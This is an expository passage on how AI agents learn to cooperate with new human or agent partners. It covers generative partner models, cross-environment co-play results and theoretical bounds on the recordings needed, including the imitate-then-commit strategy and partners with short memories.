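A generative partner model is meant to get more partners from the same data. TALENTS learns from games that the agents in a population play with one another, then produces new partners, including some whose behaviour lies between that of existing agents. Recordings of human games could replace the simulated ones, and *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* adds a small amount of human data.

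Such a model can produce a million partners from a few dozen, but it doesn't add information about what people do. The TALENTS paper acknowledges that its agent can generalize only to partners who behave much like those in the training data. Still, its experiments with people show that an agent can cooperate well with humans after learning about partners only from simulations.

Training in more kitchen layouts may also reduce the need for human data. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on arbitrary layouts might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, closer to those people use. Cross-Environment Co-Play tests that idea together with population training. In games with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, its agent scored higher than four population-based alternatives trained for those layouts, although it had never trained on either. It also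 outscored an agent trained by self-play on many layouts.

But varied surroundings were not enough without varied partners. In a simpler game where two agents have to reach the same goal, the self-play agent coped well with new goal positions, but when its partner was also new, it scored about half as much as the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent. The study didn't include an agent trained on human recordings, so it doesn't show how much such data would have added.

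### What assumptions about rationality can't replace

These experiments don't show how many recordings an agent needs in principle. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) derives bounds on this number for a repeated game in which each player has a private type that determines its payoffs. The paper's example is an AI assistant joining the surgeons in a hospital. One round is a whole operation, and a type might be an experienced surgeon who prefers to work fast. The agent has recordings of K earlier pairings of surgeons, each T rounds long, and is then paired with a new surgeon whose type it doesn't know.

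They assume two things about the surgeons:

- They are consistent. Whoever the other player is, a surgeon almost always earns, on average, nearly as much as the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of moves.
- They are compatible. Any two of them almost always earn nearly as much as in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium can improve on for one player without making the other worse off.

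The agent aims for low altruistic regret, which is how much less its partner earns than it would in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for that partner. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

Consistency alone isn't enough. Suppose the agent cooks either onion or tomato soup, and the partner likes only one of them but can't affect which it gets. All the partner's actions are equally good for it, so any behaviour counts as consistent and need not show which soup it likes. In a game with this structure, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that even unlimited recordings can leave the agent guessing, with a 50% chance of being wrong.

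Compatibility isn't enough either, because members of a population may cooperate only with those who know their customs. In the authentication example, there are N actions, and the last one is useless. Each player opens with a code of k − 1 moves chosen from the others, and in round k has to give the right answer to the other's code. Members know all the answers, but a newcomer has to learn them from recordings. If the newcomer gets the answer wrong, its partner takes the useless action for the rest of the game. The newcomer's expected altruistic regret is then at least

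((T − k)/e) × ((N − 2)/(N − 1)) × min{ ½, ((N − 1)^(k−1) − 1)/(2K + 1) }

If a code is four moves long and each move is one of ten useful actions, there are 10,000 possible codes. Until the newcomer has almost 10,000 recordings, the bound stays at about 17% of everything its partner could have earned after the handshake. With 100,000 recordings, the bound falls to 1.7%. Each extra move in the code multiplies the number of recordings needed by ten.

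A partner who ruins its own payoff over a failed handshake isn't consistent, so one might hope that assuming both properties would solve the problem. Theorem 4.5 shows that it doesn't. For some populations that are both consistent and compatible, the regret is still at least proportional to

(T − k) × min{ ½, (N^(k−2) − 1)/(2K + 1) }

so the number of recordings needed still grows exponentially with the length of the handshake. After a failed handshake, these partners look after their own interests, but like the partner waiting for soup, they may never reveal what would help them.

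Knowing that partners are rational therefore can't replace data about their customs. The same is true in the two-plan game, where a rational partner might follow either plan, but here the bound also gives the amount of missing data. The bound is consistent with the Hanabi results, where a best response trained on the 3,079 open games scored well below one trained on the full set of recordings.

Consistency limits how long the handshake can be, because a player may lose payoff during it. If players tolerate an average loss of ε per round over T rounds, the proof allows a handshake of about εT rounds. With a tolerance of 5% over 100 rounds, the handshake can last about five rounds.

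### Imitating first and committing later

Rationality is more useful once the agent has got through the handshake. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a strategy called imitate-then-commit:

1. For the first T̃ rounds, the agent acts as members of the population did in the same situation in the recordings.
2. It counts how often each pair of actions occurred in those rounds.
3. It picks one of its partner's actions at random, in proportion to how often the partner used it.
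4. For the rest of the game, it plays its own actions in the proportions in which they accompanied that one.

If both players chose plan B throughout the opening of the two-plan game, the agent commits to B. A consistent partner can't keep playing A for long, because B would earn it much more, so the agent doesn't need to know how the population would have continued. It doesn't need to know the payoffs either. Albatross, by contrast, needs a full simulator of the game but no recordings.

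Theorem 5.3 says that the agent's average altruistic regret per round is at most

δ(K) + ε₁ + δ₁ + ((T − T̃)/T)(ε₀ + δ₀)

where δ(K) = min{ 1, N^(2(T̃+1)) T̃ ln K / K }

Here ε₀ is the average loss that consistency allows, and δ₀ is the probability that a partner exceeds it. The terms ε₁ and δ₁ are the same quantities for compatibility over the first T̃ rounds. The term δ(K) accounts for imperfect imitation and is the only one that more recordings can reduce.

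*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) gives an earlier version with T̃² in place of T̃, an extra factor for the number of types, and a cap of T̃ instead of 1. The newer cap makes more sense, because δ(K) limits the difference between two probability distributions, and that difference can't be more than 1.

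With two actions, bringing δ(K) down to 0.05 takes about 2,500 recordings for one round of imitation, 186,000 for three rounds and 6.4 million for five. Imitating a whole game of 100 rounds would take more than 10⁶⁰. These numbers are enough for any population that meets the assumptions, and a real population with predictable openings would need far fewer. But they show how much less data is needed when consistency makes it unnecessary to imitate the game after the opening rounds.

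The bound appears to leave out one source of regret. Suppose the population in the two-plan game alternates between A and B, always matching. After T̃ rounds, the partner has earned T̃, while either plan alone would have earned half that. If the agent now commits to A, the partner can play B for another T̃/2 rounds and still count as consistent over the whole game, because its earlier success makes up for the loss. This adds T̃/(2T) to the average regret, which no term in the theorem covers. The addition is small if imitation takes up a small part of the game, which is also when the strategy is most practical. Requiring partners to be consistent over the rounds after imitation, as well as over the whole game, would remove the problem.

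### Partners with short memories

The data needed for imitation grows exponentially with the length of the game when a partner's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened so far. If a partner responds only to the last m rounds, the number of situations to learn about is N^(2m), however long the game lasts. Estimating the probability of one action in a single situation to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at most 185 observations. In a game with two actions, that comes to 740 observations for a partner who remembers one round and 11,840 for one who remembers three, provided the situations come up equally often.

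Bandyopadhyay and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2010 algorithm by Chakraborty and Stone, in which an agent learns a nearly best response to partners with limited memory. It does so with high probability and in a tractable number of steps. The agent can learn during play, so it doesn't need recordings of the population. However, the guarantee covers only these partners, not those who adapt in more complicated ways.

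A partner with a short memory can still be unforgiving. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round needs to remember just one round. But if the agent defects once, this player will defect forever, because in each later round it sees its own defection from the round before. The agent could learn this rule from very few observations, but if it experimented by defecting, it would lose the chance to benefit from what it learned. Recordings of other people's games would let it learn the rule without setting off the permanent defection.
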